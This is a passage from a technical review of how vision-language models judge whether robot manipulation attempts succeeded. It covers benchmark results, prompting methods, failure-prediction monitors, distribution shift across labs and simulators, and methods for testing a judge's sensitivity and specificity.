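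The evidence that the method helps is weaker for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.714 on the same recordings, above Robometer's 0.648, and Memmel and colleagues report that the method improved it, but less than it improved smaller models. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.734 but did about as well with a single prompt. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained Argon on these recordings, because the method did help Argon on their own set of 54 attempts. This is plausible but unproven. On a third test, in which the model gives a grade from 1 to 5, Astra with Describe and Assess had an average error of 0.63, the same as GPT-5.5, an older model, with a single prompt and very high reasoning effort.

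In an ablation with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a single prompt had a tau of 0.486. Separating description from assessment, with no other change, lowered it to 0.343. Adding only the written success criterion raised it to 0.561, and the full method reached 0.626. (The paper's prose gives larger gains than its table does.) The separation helped only once the object list kept the necessary details in the text. A developer who wants a quick improvement could start with the success criterion, which fits in one prompt. Andrade and colleagues' two-step method for judging software agents relied on a similar idea.

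The main weakness is that the assessing call doesn't receive the video. If the description places the peg "in the hole" without giving its height, no later step can recover the missing 3 mm. Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that precise spatial relations are hard to put into words and that the descriptions sometimes include things that didn't happen. The scores can also be misleading. In one attempt to weigh out exactly 16 g of coffee, the robot stopped at 14.8 g. The model correctly classified this as a failure but gave it a final score of 92, which would have passed an acceptance threshold of 90.

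Judging each recording cost 1.5 to 6 US cents and took 24 to 58 seconds, depending on the Gemini model. Judging 1,000 attempts one after another would cost $15 to $60 and take 7 to 16 hours.

### Force, touch and sound

Force readings and sound can supply evidence of contact that the images lack and that better questions and crops can't recover. As a robot pushes a peg into a hole, the downward force rises sharply when the peg reaches the bottom, but also when it lands on the rim. The gripper's height at that moment can distinguish the two cases, because the gripper is higher when the peg is on the rim. Sound can help show that a connector has clicked into place.

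A developer could give such readings to a VLM as a graph or as text, for example "12 newtons, 3 mm above the seated position". It is not yet known whether this improves the VLM's verdicts on either benchmark. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that FailBench's hardest sources already include contact signals, so someone could run the same judge on the same attempts with and without those signals.

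Liang and colleagues list two methods that use other signals: FIERCE, which combines video with joint readings and the robot's actions to estimate the risk of failure, and TaRL, which estimates progress from touch sensors without a foundation model. Neither was among the judges they tested. More sensors won't always help. In Bedi's simulated insertions, adding force readings to the joint data made no measurable difference.

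### Monitors inside the robot's policy

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and produce movements. A monitor can read a VLA's internal representations while the robot is working and estimate whether the attempt will fail. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed one such monitor, VLA-TuG, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. At every step, VLA-TuG takes the VLA's representations of the main camera image, the wrist camera image and the instruction, averages each one, and joins the results into a list of 6,144 numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the attempt so far, turns these numbers into a failure score. When the score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and predicts one of ten types of failure, such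 as a failed grasp. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step.

Podolinsky and colleagues trained the monitor to recognize what comes before a failure. For each failed attempt, people marked when the failure became obvious, and they trained the monitor only on the steps up to that point. A monitor trained on later steps could learn to recognize a dropped apple, but by then it would be too late to prevent the drop. On unfamiliar tasks, the area under the monitor's early-detection curve was up to 30% larger than that of the best competing learned monitor.

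The threshold comes from a separate set of attempts with known outcomes. The developer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α, a minimum early-detection rate β and a tolerance δ, and the procedure looks for thresholds that satisfy

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 0.10, β = 0.80 and δ = 0.05, at most 10% of successful attempts should trigger an alarm, and at least 80% of failing attempts should trigger one before they fail. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that violates either requirement.

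This guarantee assumes that later attempts resemble the calibration set. When the procedure could certify a threshold, both targets held in every run, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for competing monitors. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the competitors. The abstract applies the 86% figure to missed failures as well, but the paper's fuller results summary mentions only false alarms.

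A monitor like this can't replace a judge of completion, because it forecasts failure during an attempt and doesn't check the final state of the task. It also depends on access to one policy's internals, and developers have to retrain it for a different policy. Hidden evidence is still a problem, because the policy computes its representations from its own cameras, and the monitor has no view of the inside of the bowl if none of them shows it. The monitor has some advantages over a judge that receives one image per second, since it reads every policy step and may detect that the policy is in an unfamiliar situation.

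The two approaches can work together. Sentinel, which Navasardyan and colleagues describe as a hybrid, checks the policy's actions statistically for erratic behaviour and uses a VLM to detect when the robot has stopped making progress.

### Looking again

When the recording doesn't show whether the task succeeded, the robot can collect more evidence. It could back its gripper away from the bowl, hold its wrist camera above the rim and send the judge a new image. To check a plug, it could pull gently on the cable.

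In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, something blocks the view in 300, and the judge is 95% accurate when the view is clear. If a second look gave a clear view in 240 of the 300, the judge could give verdicts on 940 attempts instead of 700, with about 47 errors. The 300 extra looks would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

Touching the object is riskier, because it can change the outcome. Pressing on a half-inserted peg may seat it, and pulling on a loose plug may remove it. The check would then show the state after the touch, but the developer wants to know whether the policy's own attempt succeeded. This matters a great deal for a training reward, because the policy would get credit for work the check did.

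FailBench and RRM-Bench-1K don't test either kind of check, because a judge can't request new evidence from a finished recording. Liang and colleagues list choosing or requesting the decisive view as a direction for research. Their paired recordings could be used for a first test, in which a judge would receive the reduced view and could request one other camera. The test would measure how often the judge requested another view when it needed one, and whether it chose the right camera. It wouldn't measure whether a real robot could reach the new viewpoint safely.

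### Letting the judge abstain

Adding "cannot tell" to the allowed answers would take almost no effort, but neither benchmark tested it. ProgressLM's "N/A" answer is only a partial substitute. Two other methods produce some measure of uncertainty: WARP-RM predicts a range of possible progress values, and RARM gives less weight to uncertain matches to a reference. According to Liang and colleagues, nobody has tested whether that uncertainty rises when the camera doesn't capture the outcome.

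Until a judge can abstain reliably, a developer could withhold the verdict when answers disagree, for example between two cameras or two models. This would catch some doubtful cases, but agreement is weak evidence that the outcome was visible. On the RRM-Bench-1K videos that show nothing of the task, several models mostly gave the same answer, "closer", in pair queries. On FailBench, the three strongest models were all wrong on 134 attempts, so a rule that accepted only their unanimous verdicts would have accepted all 134 errors. (Navasardyan and colleagues write "any of the top three", but each model alone made far more errors than that.)

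## Judging under conditions the model was not built for

A judge that does well in one laboratory can do badly in another, even when the cameras in both show everything it needs. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of use and those in which developers trained or tested the judge. At least six things can change.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Appearance | The developer moves the camera, dims the lights, replaces a metal bowl with a glass one or buys a different arm |
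| Task | A judge tested on apples and bowls has to decide whether a robot unclipped a cable |
| Wording | "Put the apple in the bowl" becomes "the bowl should end up with the apple in it" |
| Rule for success | One laboratory accepts any apple that ends up in the bowl, while another rejects the attempt if the robot dropped the apple on the way |
| Share of successes | A better policy raises the success rate from 20% to 80% |
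| Medium | A judge tested on real footage receives simulated or generated video |

A change of appearance, task, wording or medium can make a judge misread an attempt it would otherwise have judged correctly. If the rule changes, the judge may read every image as well as before and still give wrong verdicts. If the success rate changes, the judge's error rates may stay the same, but the chance that a given verdict is correct changes. For instance, when most attempts succeed, a larger share of its "failure" verdicts are mistakes.

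A moved camera can also hide the outcome, which is the separate problem of missing evidence.

From the start, researchers tested whether judges worked outside their training conditions. In 2023, Du and colleagues tried their fine-tuned Flamingo model on unfamiliar instructions and changed scenes. Since then, according to Navasardyan and colleagues, developers have mostly tested their judges on the same datasets they used to build them.

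### One judge, many sources

FailBench tests 13 judges with the same question on recordings from 14 sources. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures, and its worst and best source.

| Judge | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 (RH20T, REASSEMBLE) | 0.90 (RoboFAC) |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.58 (REASSEMBLE) | 0.95 (RoboFAC) |
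| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.49 (REASSEMBLE) | 0.90 (RoboFAC) |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 (REASSEMBLE) | 0.85 (RoboFAC) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.65 | 0.53 (REASSEMBLE) | 0.83 (RoboFAC) |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.50 (PhAIL) | 0.85 (BDV2Fail) |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.48 (simulated Robometer) | 0.82 (RoboFAC) |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 0.61 | 0.49 (REASSEMBLE) | 0.75 (UR5-Fail) |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.59 | 0.50 (three sources) | 0.83 (RoboFAC) |
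| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 0.54 | 0.43 (PhAIL) | 0.70 (UR5-Fail) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.46 (BDV2Fail) | 0.58 (BotFails, SimplerEnv) |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0.50 (several sources) | 0.55 (ArmnetBench) |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.50 | 0.43 (RoboFAC) | 0.64 (BDV2Fail) |

Gemini had the best mean score, 0.77, which corresponds to about one wrong verdict in four. The mean is a poor guide to how well Gemini would judge in a new laboratory, because its scores on the individual sources have a standard deviation of about 0.10. A developer who had tested Gemini only on RoboFAC, where it was wrong once in ten attempts, would not have expected it to be wrong four times in ten on REASSEMBLE.

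The ranking of the judges also changes between sources. Gemini beat Gemma by 0.22 on PhAIL but lost to it by 0.07 on ArmnetBench, a set of policy attempts on low-cost SO-101 arms. Both gaps stayed about the same when Navasardyan and colleagues reran the two models for their cropping experiments. Gemma's lead on RH20T shrank from 0.11 to 0.01 in the reruns, so a difference between two judges on one source can also come from the settings or from chance.

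FailBench can't show which kind of shift causes these differences, because its sources differ in robot, camera, task, labelling rule and the origin of the failures all at once. The robot alone doesn't explain them well, since PhAIL and REASSEMBLE both used Franka arms, yet Gemini scored 0.89 on one and 0.60 on the other. Navasardyan and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and the type of robot when they informally inspected errors.

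Models from late 2026 may do better. Chen, whose specialist judge RoboJev dates from October 2026, also tested general-purpose models on ArmnetBench. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had balanced accuracies of 92% to 93%, although they received only four images from one camera. On FailBench's sample from the same collection, the best of the older models scored 0.78 with video from three cameras. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. FailBench used only attempts by the policy with the highest success rate, while Chen's sample covers seven policies, and weaker policies may fail more obviously.

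The newer models had no such advantage on a second collection, 459 recordings that Robometer's developers had held out from training. The same four models scored 74% to 79% when Chen tested them on it, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on FailBench's 120 clips from Robometer's held-out recordings. This comparison is also loose, because FailBench left out clips labelled as partial progress and the one robot with a moving camera. Still, it suggests that a stronger model's accuracy also depends on the source of the recordings. GPT-6 Astra scored 15 percentage points lower on this collection than on Chen's first.

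### Specialists and the models they came from

Developers often respond to a weak judge by fine-tuning a model on robot attempts. On FailBench, all five of these specialists scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. That comparison is partly unfair, because the specialists have three to eight billion parameters and some of the general-purpose models are much larger. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore also compared each specialist with the model it was fine-tuned from, using the same prompt, settings and images.

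| Specialist | Difference from starting model | Specialist's mean | Starting model | Starting model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViFailback-8B | −0.088 | 0.587 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.675 |
| RoboReward-8B | −0.057 | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | −0.040 | 0.514 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | −0.003 | 0.503 | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.506 |
| Guardian | −0.002 | 0.627 | InternVL3-8B | 0.629 |

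Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made these models worse outside the data their developers had used. The table supports this for three of the five models. A difference of 0.002 or 0.003 is too small to be meaningful, and FailSense's starting model was already at chance, so fine-tuning could hardly make it worse.

Guardian nearly tied its starting model overall because a lower average on 11 of FailBench's sources offset large gains on the other two, which Guardian's developers built. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.578 to 0.742 on UR5-Fail and from 0.560 to 0.850 on BDV2Fail, which together added 0.035 to the overall mean. On the other 11 sources, the average fell from 0.639 to 0.596, which lowered the overall mean by 0.037. On PhAIL, one of those 11, the score fell from 0.732 to 0.500.

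Guardian's scores on its two home sources nearly match the figures its developers published, 0.77 and 0.85, so its low scores elsewhere are unlikely to come from running the model incorrectly.

Further training does not always make a judge better than its starting model on recordings from its own developers. RoboFAC-7B, which is strongly biased towards "failure", scored 0.533 on its developers' recordings, while its starting model scored 0.683. On the clips from RoboReward's developers, RoboReward-8B and its starting model both scored 0.710.

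### More training at home, less accuracy elsewhere

RoboJev shows the same trade-off in a more closely controlled comparison. Chen built it by fine-tuning the language layers of JEV-27B-VL, a 27-billion-parameter model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. The training data consisted of 52,598 recorded attempts, including 1,388 from ArmnetBench. Chen then compared RoboJev with the original model on the same images and instructions.

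| Test set | Attempts | RoboJev | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmnetBench, all test attempts (balanced accuracy) | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| ArmnetBench, two tasks left out of training (balanced accuracy) | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Unseen laboratories and robots (balanced accuracy) | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Unseen laboratories and robots (AUROC) | 459 | 0.890 | 0.900 |

RoboJev gained 7.1 percentage points on the familiar robot, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.5. The gain on the two unfamiliar tasks with the same robot was one more correct verdict in 80. The gain disappeared in unfamiliar laboratories, where the AUROC difference has an interval from −0.022 to +0.003, so the starting model may be slightly better or the two may be equal. One of the eight laboratory settings supplies 218 of the 459 attempts, so these scores depend heavily on it.

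RoboJev kept most of its starting model's ability to transfer, partly by design. During training, Chen penalized the model whenever its probabilities on certain research recordings moved away from the starting model's. A version trained without the penalty had an AUROC of 0.847 in the unseen laboratories. Each version comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between the versions could be chance.

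Chen's results for an earlier, smaller model with four billion parameters show the trade-off in steps. Chen fine-tuned the model, then tested it with only part of the change applied to its weights.

| Share of the fine-tuning applied | Balanced accuracy, ArmnetBench | Balanced accuracy, unseen laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| 50% | 86.8% | 69.0% |
| 75% | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| 100% | 89.1% | 61.4% |

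The rows differ only in the strength of the fine-tuning, so this is the clearest evidence that the same training can improve a judge under the conditions it was trained on and make it worse under others. A developer who tested only on ArmnetBench would have chosen a strength of 75% or 100%, the two worst settings for any other laboratory.

Even a judge that still ranks attempts well can give wrong verdicts after a shift, because its probabilities may no longer match actual success rates. Chen sorted RoboJev's probabilities into ten bands and compared the average probability in each band with the actual success rate. The average gap was 0.032 on ArmnetBench and 0.148 in the unseen laboratories, where RoboJev often underestimated the chance of success. If attempts that score around 0.45 succeed 60% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 marks them as failures even though most succeeded.

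Robometer-4B, another specialist, had this problem to a greater degree. On the same 459 recordings, its AUROC was 0.818, but its balanced accuracy at Chen's fixed threshold was only 59.8%. In most pairs of one success and one failure, it scored the success higher, but the threshold was in the wrong place to separate them.

Chen worked alone, looked at the test sets while developing the models, and used labels from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol for part of the training data. Working alone and looking at the test sets both make the results less certain, but they would more likely raise RoboJev's scores than those of its starting model. The lack of a gain in new laboratories is therefore easier to believe than the size of the gain on ArmnetBench.

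### Where robot-specific training seems to help

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite of FailBench's result for the same pair of models. On a scale from 1 to 5, RoboReward-8B's grades differed from the correct grade by an average of 0.665, compared with 0.892 for its starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

The starting model is the same in both papers, so the baseline can't explain the conflict. The data and the metric differ.

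Lee and colleagues took most of their recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Nearly all of those demonstrations succeed, so the researchers created failures by changing the instruction that went with a video. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Other data came from RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts by learned policies.

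By design, the training and test sets share no task descriptions. But the test recordings come from the same collections as the training recordings, often with the same robots and cameras, and the same procedure produced the constructed failures in both sets. The test therefore measures how well the model handles new tasks much more than how well it handles a new laboratory. The table separates the two parts of the test.

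| Judge | Error on Open X-Embodiment recordings | Error on RoboArena recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.894 | 0.847 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.660 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 1.036 | 0.929 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.847 | 0.806 |

The 8B model improves about a third as much on RoboArena as on the other recordings, as one would expect if much of the training had taught it to recognise the constructed failures.

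Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without any constructed failures. Its error on RoboArena hardly changed, at 0.797, but its overall error rose to 1.450, well above the starting model's 1.032. They conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one type of robot, are too narrow to teach a general judge. A simpler explanation for part of the rise is that, without the constructed failures, every Open X-Embodiment recording in the training set had the top grade, so the model could learn to give a 5 to anything that looked like those recordings. Both explanations imply that a judge learns to reject only the kinds of failure it has been shown, as Liang and colleagues say of success detectors in general.

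The metric also matters, because a judge can get closer to the right grade without changing its verdict. Suppose an attempt deserves a 2, the starting model gives it a 4, and the specialist gives it a 3. The specialist's error is half as large, but if only a 5 counts as success, both models reject the attempt. The specialist and its starting model tied on the 100 FailBench clips taken from Lee and colleagues' own test set, where grades were converted to success or failure. With so few clips, a modest difference could go unnoticed, and FailBench left out the attempts graded 4, where knowing the grading scale probably helps most.

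RoboReward-8B's other results on FailBench support the same conclusion. It scored about the same as its starting model on RoboArena (0.690 against 0.680), which it had trained on, but far lower on the simulated Robometer recordings (0.483 against 0.673) and on UR5-Fail (0.514 against 0.609). Most likely, its training helped with familiar collections and a particular grading scale but did not make it better at telling success from failure in new places.

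In January 2026, RoboReward-8B also beat every general-purpose model on its developers' benchmark. That lead has gone.

| Judge | Average error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Describe and Assess | 0.63 | Memmel and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 0.63 | Memmel and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | Memmel and colleagues |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | Lee and colleagues |
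| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | Lee and colleagues |
| Robometer | 0.75 | Memmel and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | Lee and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | Lee and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | Lee and colleagues |

RoboReward-8B can still be useful, because the margin is small, at most 0.035 of a grade, and a laboratory can run this open model on its own hardware. But the newer scores remove the evidence that a small specialized model outperforms the best general-purpose models, even on the tasks it was built for.

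Robometer offers better evidence that robot-specific training can transfer. Memmel and colleagues recorded 54 new attempts by a two-armed robot at tasks such as building a tower of five blocks, so none of the judges could have trained on them. Robometer's rankings of these attempts had a Kendall's tau of 0.56, compared with about 0.44 for Gemini 3 Flash with a single prompt. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.67 with the Describe and Assess prompts, without any training on robot data.

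Memmel and colleagues' comparison shows that a trained judge can beat an untrained one on new recordings. It doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the training, because they did not test the model that Robometer's developers started from. FailBench compares five specialists with the models they were trained from, but Robometer isn't one of them.

### TOPReward on its own test set and on others

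Judges that need no training on robot data depend on their source too. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, gave ordinary VLMs a prompt stating that the video shows a robot completing the task and asking whether that is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "True". (This is a different Chen from RoboJev's author.)

To detect success, they extended this score. They showed the model progressively longer clips of an attempt and calculated a margin for each:

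margin = log P("True") − log P("False")

The method subtracts the average margin of the first three clips from that of the last three, so an attempt scores highly if the model's output shifts toward success as the video goes on. It then combines this score with the answer to a direct yes-or-no question about the full video.

On 279 of the researchers' own recordings, 150 of which showed successes, the method had an AUROC of 0.965 with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 0.939 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Robometer-4B, a model trained for this purpose, reached 0.930.

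TOPReward did badly when Memmel and colleagues tested it with an 8B Qwen model. Its average error on RoboReward's benchmark was 1.80 grades, compared with 1.607 for the worst of the 22 models in Lee and colleagues' January table. On the 54 new recordings, its tau was 0.24, which means it put 62% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. An AUROC of 0.939 means that 94% of success–failure pairs are in the right order.

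Model size explains little of this, because going from 32B to 8B reduced performance by only 0.026 on the developers' own recordings. Three other differences probably matter more. The first is the recordings themselves. The second is that Memmel and colleagues describe a score based on the "True" answer alone, without the extended version for detecting success. The third is that the grading benchmark penalises a score on the wrong scale even if it ranks the attempts correctly.

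The scale of TOPReward's scores is a weakness. On 150 successful attempts with the correct instruction, its average score was −1.68, equivalent to a probability of about 0.19. A developer who read these probabilities as the chance of success and set a threshold of 0.5 would reject most of these attempts.

Robometer's scores also vary. Its AUROC was 0.930 on the 279 recordings from TOPReward's developers and 0.777 on Chen's ArmnetBench test, although both sets come from the same family of low-cost arms. A single published score is therefore weak evidence of how well either method will work in a new laboratory.

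### The same task in other words

A judge has to evaluate the new task when the instruction names a different one, and give the same verdict when only the wording changes. These are separate abilities, and most of the evidence concerns the first.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge can match videos to instructions. They scored 20 videos against 20 instructions and adjusted the scores so that each video's scores and each instruction's scores added up to one. Guessing would give the correct match 0.05. TOPReward, an untrained judge, gave it 0.42 with the 8B model, and Robometer, a trained judge, gave it 0.15. Memmel and colleagues ran a similar test on other recordings, but report that the trained judges separated matching from mismatched instructions while the untrained baselines, including TOPReward, did not. The two teams normalised their scores differently, which may account for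 some of the disagreement, but it remains unclear whether trained or untrained judges follow instructions better.

There is less evidence on paraphrases. Chen calls sensitivity to phrasing a known failure mode of these reward models and cites *RoboRMBench*, by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), which examines contradictory rewards for the same recording under reworded instructions. Chen did not test RoboJev for this sensitivity. Memmel and colleagues wrote nine paraphrases of each instruction with the help of a VLM and scored every recording with all ten versions. But they published only combined scores, which do not show how often rewording changed the result. This could be calculated from their data by counting how many of the 54 recordings receive different verdicts under different wordings of the same instruction.

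Some benchmarks leave out difficulties that a judge could face in a laboratory. Lee and colleagues used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar of the instructions in their data, so their test doesn't represent mistyped instructions such as "palce the dishes in the rack".

The text around an instruction can matter as much as the instruction itself. TOPReward works best when the model receives the bare prompt, without the formatting that chat systems add around a user's message. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro always adds this formatting. On successful demonstrations, the correlation between TOPReward's scores and the order of the frames was 0.43 with Gemini and 0.87 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Chen and colleagues think the formatting may partly explain the gap. A developer who moves a judge from a local model to a commercial one may introduce this kind of shift without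 changing the question.

Monitors that read a robot policy's internal representations have similar weaknesses. Navasardyan and colleagues note that they lose accuracy with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. SAFECAST, a training method that exposes the monitor to such variations, recovers part of the lost accuracy.

### Simulated and generated video

Simulation is attractive for testing a judge because the program can determine whether each attempt succeeded. The 13 judges ranked almost exactly the same on FailBench's two simulated sources as on its real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.95, and the simulated sources were only 1.3 percentage points easier on average. By these overall measures, simulation looks like a good substitute for real data.

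Navasardyan and colleagues warn that simulation hides differences between judges, because they found a variance of 0.0135 on real recordings and 0.0089 in simulation. Their published averages don't support this, since the gap between the best and worst judge is the same on the real sources (0.50 to 0.76) and the simulated ones (0.51 to 0.77).

The two simulated sources rank Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in opposite order, which is a better reason for caution. Gemini scored 0.82 and Qwen 0.71 on the recordings from Robometer's simulator set, but on SimplerEnv Gemini scored 0.72 and Qwen 0.79. A developer who chose a judge using SimplerEnv alone would have picked Qwen, which did worse than Gemini on nine of the 11 real sources and tied with it on another.

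Generated video departs further from the conditions a judge was built for. A world model, which is a learned video simulator, predicts what the cameras would show if the robot made certain movements, but its predictions need not obey physics. An apple released above a bowl may pass through the rim, or appear inside the bowl without having fallen. A judge that learned from real footage that apples released above a bowl end up in it may accept such a video as showing success.

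WorldGym used GPT-4o to judge such video. Its check of the judge found a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on attempts by the policy RT-1, but that check doesn't cover judging such video.

FailBench gives some idea of how much that 0.89 can change. SimplerEnv contains simulated attempts by RT-1 and a related policy, and GPT-4o scored 0.63 on them. The tasks, prompts and failures probably differ too, so we can't attribute the whole gap of 0.26 to the medium. Still, the same judge was far less accurate on different footage of the same family of policies. A more direct check would be to have people label a sample of the generated videos, as WorldFailBench does, and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels.

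Generated video also makes it unclear whether "success" should refer to the video or to the real robot. If the world model wrongly shows the apple landing in the bowl, a judge that answers "success" has described the video correctly, even though the policy may have failed on the real robot. The final success rate does not show whether an error came from the world model or the judge, and correcting the judge would not fix the world model's errors.

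### Beyond arms at a table

All of FailBench's recordings show robot arms with two-finger grippers working at a table. Only 98 of its 2,197 attempts involve two arms, and none involves a humanoid, a robot that drives around or a hand with several fingers. Navasardyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their results hold for such machines. ARMOR, another failure detector, has results from warehouse robots, but its recordings aren't public, so other researchers can't test their judges on them.

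The few results from less common robots are mixed. Memmel and colleagues' method ranked attempts by a two-armed robot fairly well. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, RoboReward-8B had the lowest overall error, 0.665, but its error was 1.394 on a University of Tokyo set of recordings of two xArm robots. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one set from Austin and 1.366 on tabletop tasks with a PR2, a large two-armed robot on wheels. Each of these sets is a single collection, and the sets differ in more than the robot.

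Task length is another limit. Lee and colleagues claim an advantage for their judges only on short tasks and leave longer, multi-stage ones to future work. Chen lists stirring and folding among the tasks that are still difficult for RoboJev.

These benchmarks offer almost no guidance on judging tasks that people carry out, such as cooking, assembly or laboratory work. Du and colleagues' 62% on first-person videos comes from a 2023 model and is a poor guide to current ones. In a 20-step procedure, several conditions would change at once. There is no gripper whose opening marks the end of an action, a mistake in the third step may leave no trace in the last frame, and success may depend on the order of the steps. A good score on a robot arm putting fruit in a bowl is not evidence that a judge can handle any of these conditions.

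## Testing a judge and correcting its counts

Because a judge's accuracy varies so much between sources, a developer has to test it where it will be used. The test should measure sensitivity, the share of successful attempts that the judge labels as successes, and specificity, the share of failed attempts that it labels as failures. The developer can then use both to correct the success rate that the judge reports.

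### Building the test

The test attempts should be a random sample of those the judge will score, with the same robot, policy, cameras and software for thinning and resizing the recordings. A person then uses evidence the judge doesn't receive to establish what happened in each attempt. They can look into the bowl for the apple, for example, or measure how far a peg sticks out. If they only watch the judge's video, they may make the same mistake as the judge, and the wrong verdict will count as correct.

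The person labelling should not know the judge's verdict and should follow a written rule that matches the judge's question. In *AutoEval*, a system that tests robot policies automatically (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators counted a drawer as open if the gap was at least 1.5 cm, but the prompt for the success classifier asked only whether the drawer was open. A gap of 1 cm fails the human rule, but the classifier could still count the drawer as open.

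Most of the failures used to test a judge should be ones the policy itself produced. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that constructed failures can leave traces of how researchers made them, and a judge can score well by recognizing those traces. Successes and failures should also come from similar scenes. For the RoboArena part of FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues took one success and one failure from each of 50 sessions with matching scenes, so recognizing the scene doesn't help a judge. In the ArmnetBench part, they balanced successes and failures within each task, so knowing which tasks are hard doesn't help either. A balanced sample doesn't show how often the policy succeeds, but it can still be used to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

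A second label should record whether the judge's images show enough to determine the outcome. The developer can then report the two error rates for each view condition, and for each task if there are enough attempts. Here is an invented example for one task.

| Judge's view | Successes judged correctly | Failures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the outcome | 58 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Does not show the outcome | 37 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
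| All attempts | 95 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The judge's balanced accuracy is 0.75, close to that of the best judges on FailBench, even though it accepts three in four of the failures hidden from the camera. A better camera position would probably help this developer more than a better prompt.

### How many failures are enough

Small tests leave a lot of doubt. If a judge catches a share p of n failures, the 95% margin of error is approximately

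margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a judge that catches 55% of 50 failures, the 95% margin of error on specificity is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 50) = 0.138, or about 14 percentage points. The true specificity could be anywhere from 41% to 69%. Halving the margin would take four times as many failures, or 200.

A perfect result is also uncertain. A judge that catches only 90% of failures in the long run has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row.

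Collecting unstaged failures from a good policy takes many attempts. If the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, a developer needs about 500 attempts to get 50 failures. With a poor policy, successes are scarce. PhAIL's part of FailBench has 67 failures and only 13 successes, so one misjudged success changes balanced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, while one misjudged failure changes it by 0.7.

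The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Fifty failures from one afternoon, with the same bowl and lighting, give a developer less information than fifty spread over several weeks.

### Baselines that ignore the video

Plain accuracy depends on the mix of outcomes:

plain accuracy = share of failures × specificity + share of successes × sensitivity

This is how RoboFAC-7B, which answers "failure" almost every time, reached a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set that was 79.7% failures.

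The test set for ViFailback, another specialist judge, is even less balanced, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that always answering "failure" would score 0.890, while the published score for one general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is 0.900, a difference of five correct verdicts out of 500. A score of 0.900 on this set could mean a balanced accuracy anywhere from 0.55 to 0.94, so it gives almost no information about how good the model is.

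A developer can look for such problems by scoring a few programs that could not possibly judge the task.

| Program | What a good score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | The metric rewards the more common outcome |
| Uses only the length of the recording | Failures run longer or shorter than successes |
| Receives the instruction but no images | Some tasks fail much more often than others |
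| Receives only the first image | The starting scene predicts the outcome |
| Returns the elapsed time as a progress score | The metric rewards scores that rise with time |

Recording length could matter on PhAIL, where 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts. If every success ended before the time limit, a program that labeled as failures all recordings that reached the limit would have a balanced accuracy of ½ × (61/67 + 13/13) = 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the best judge.

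Value-order correlation, a common measure of progress scores, is the correlation between a judge's scores and elapsed time. Liang and colleagues average it over successful attempts. A program that ignores the video and returns the elapsed time exposes a weakness in this measure by getting a perfect 1. Liang and colleagues include the program as a control in RRM-Bench-1K.

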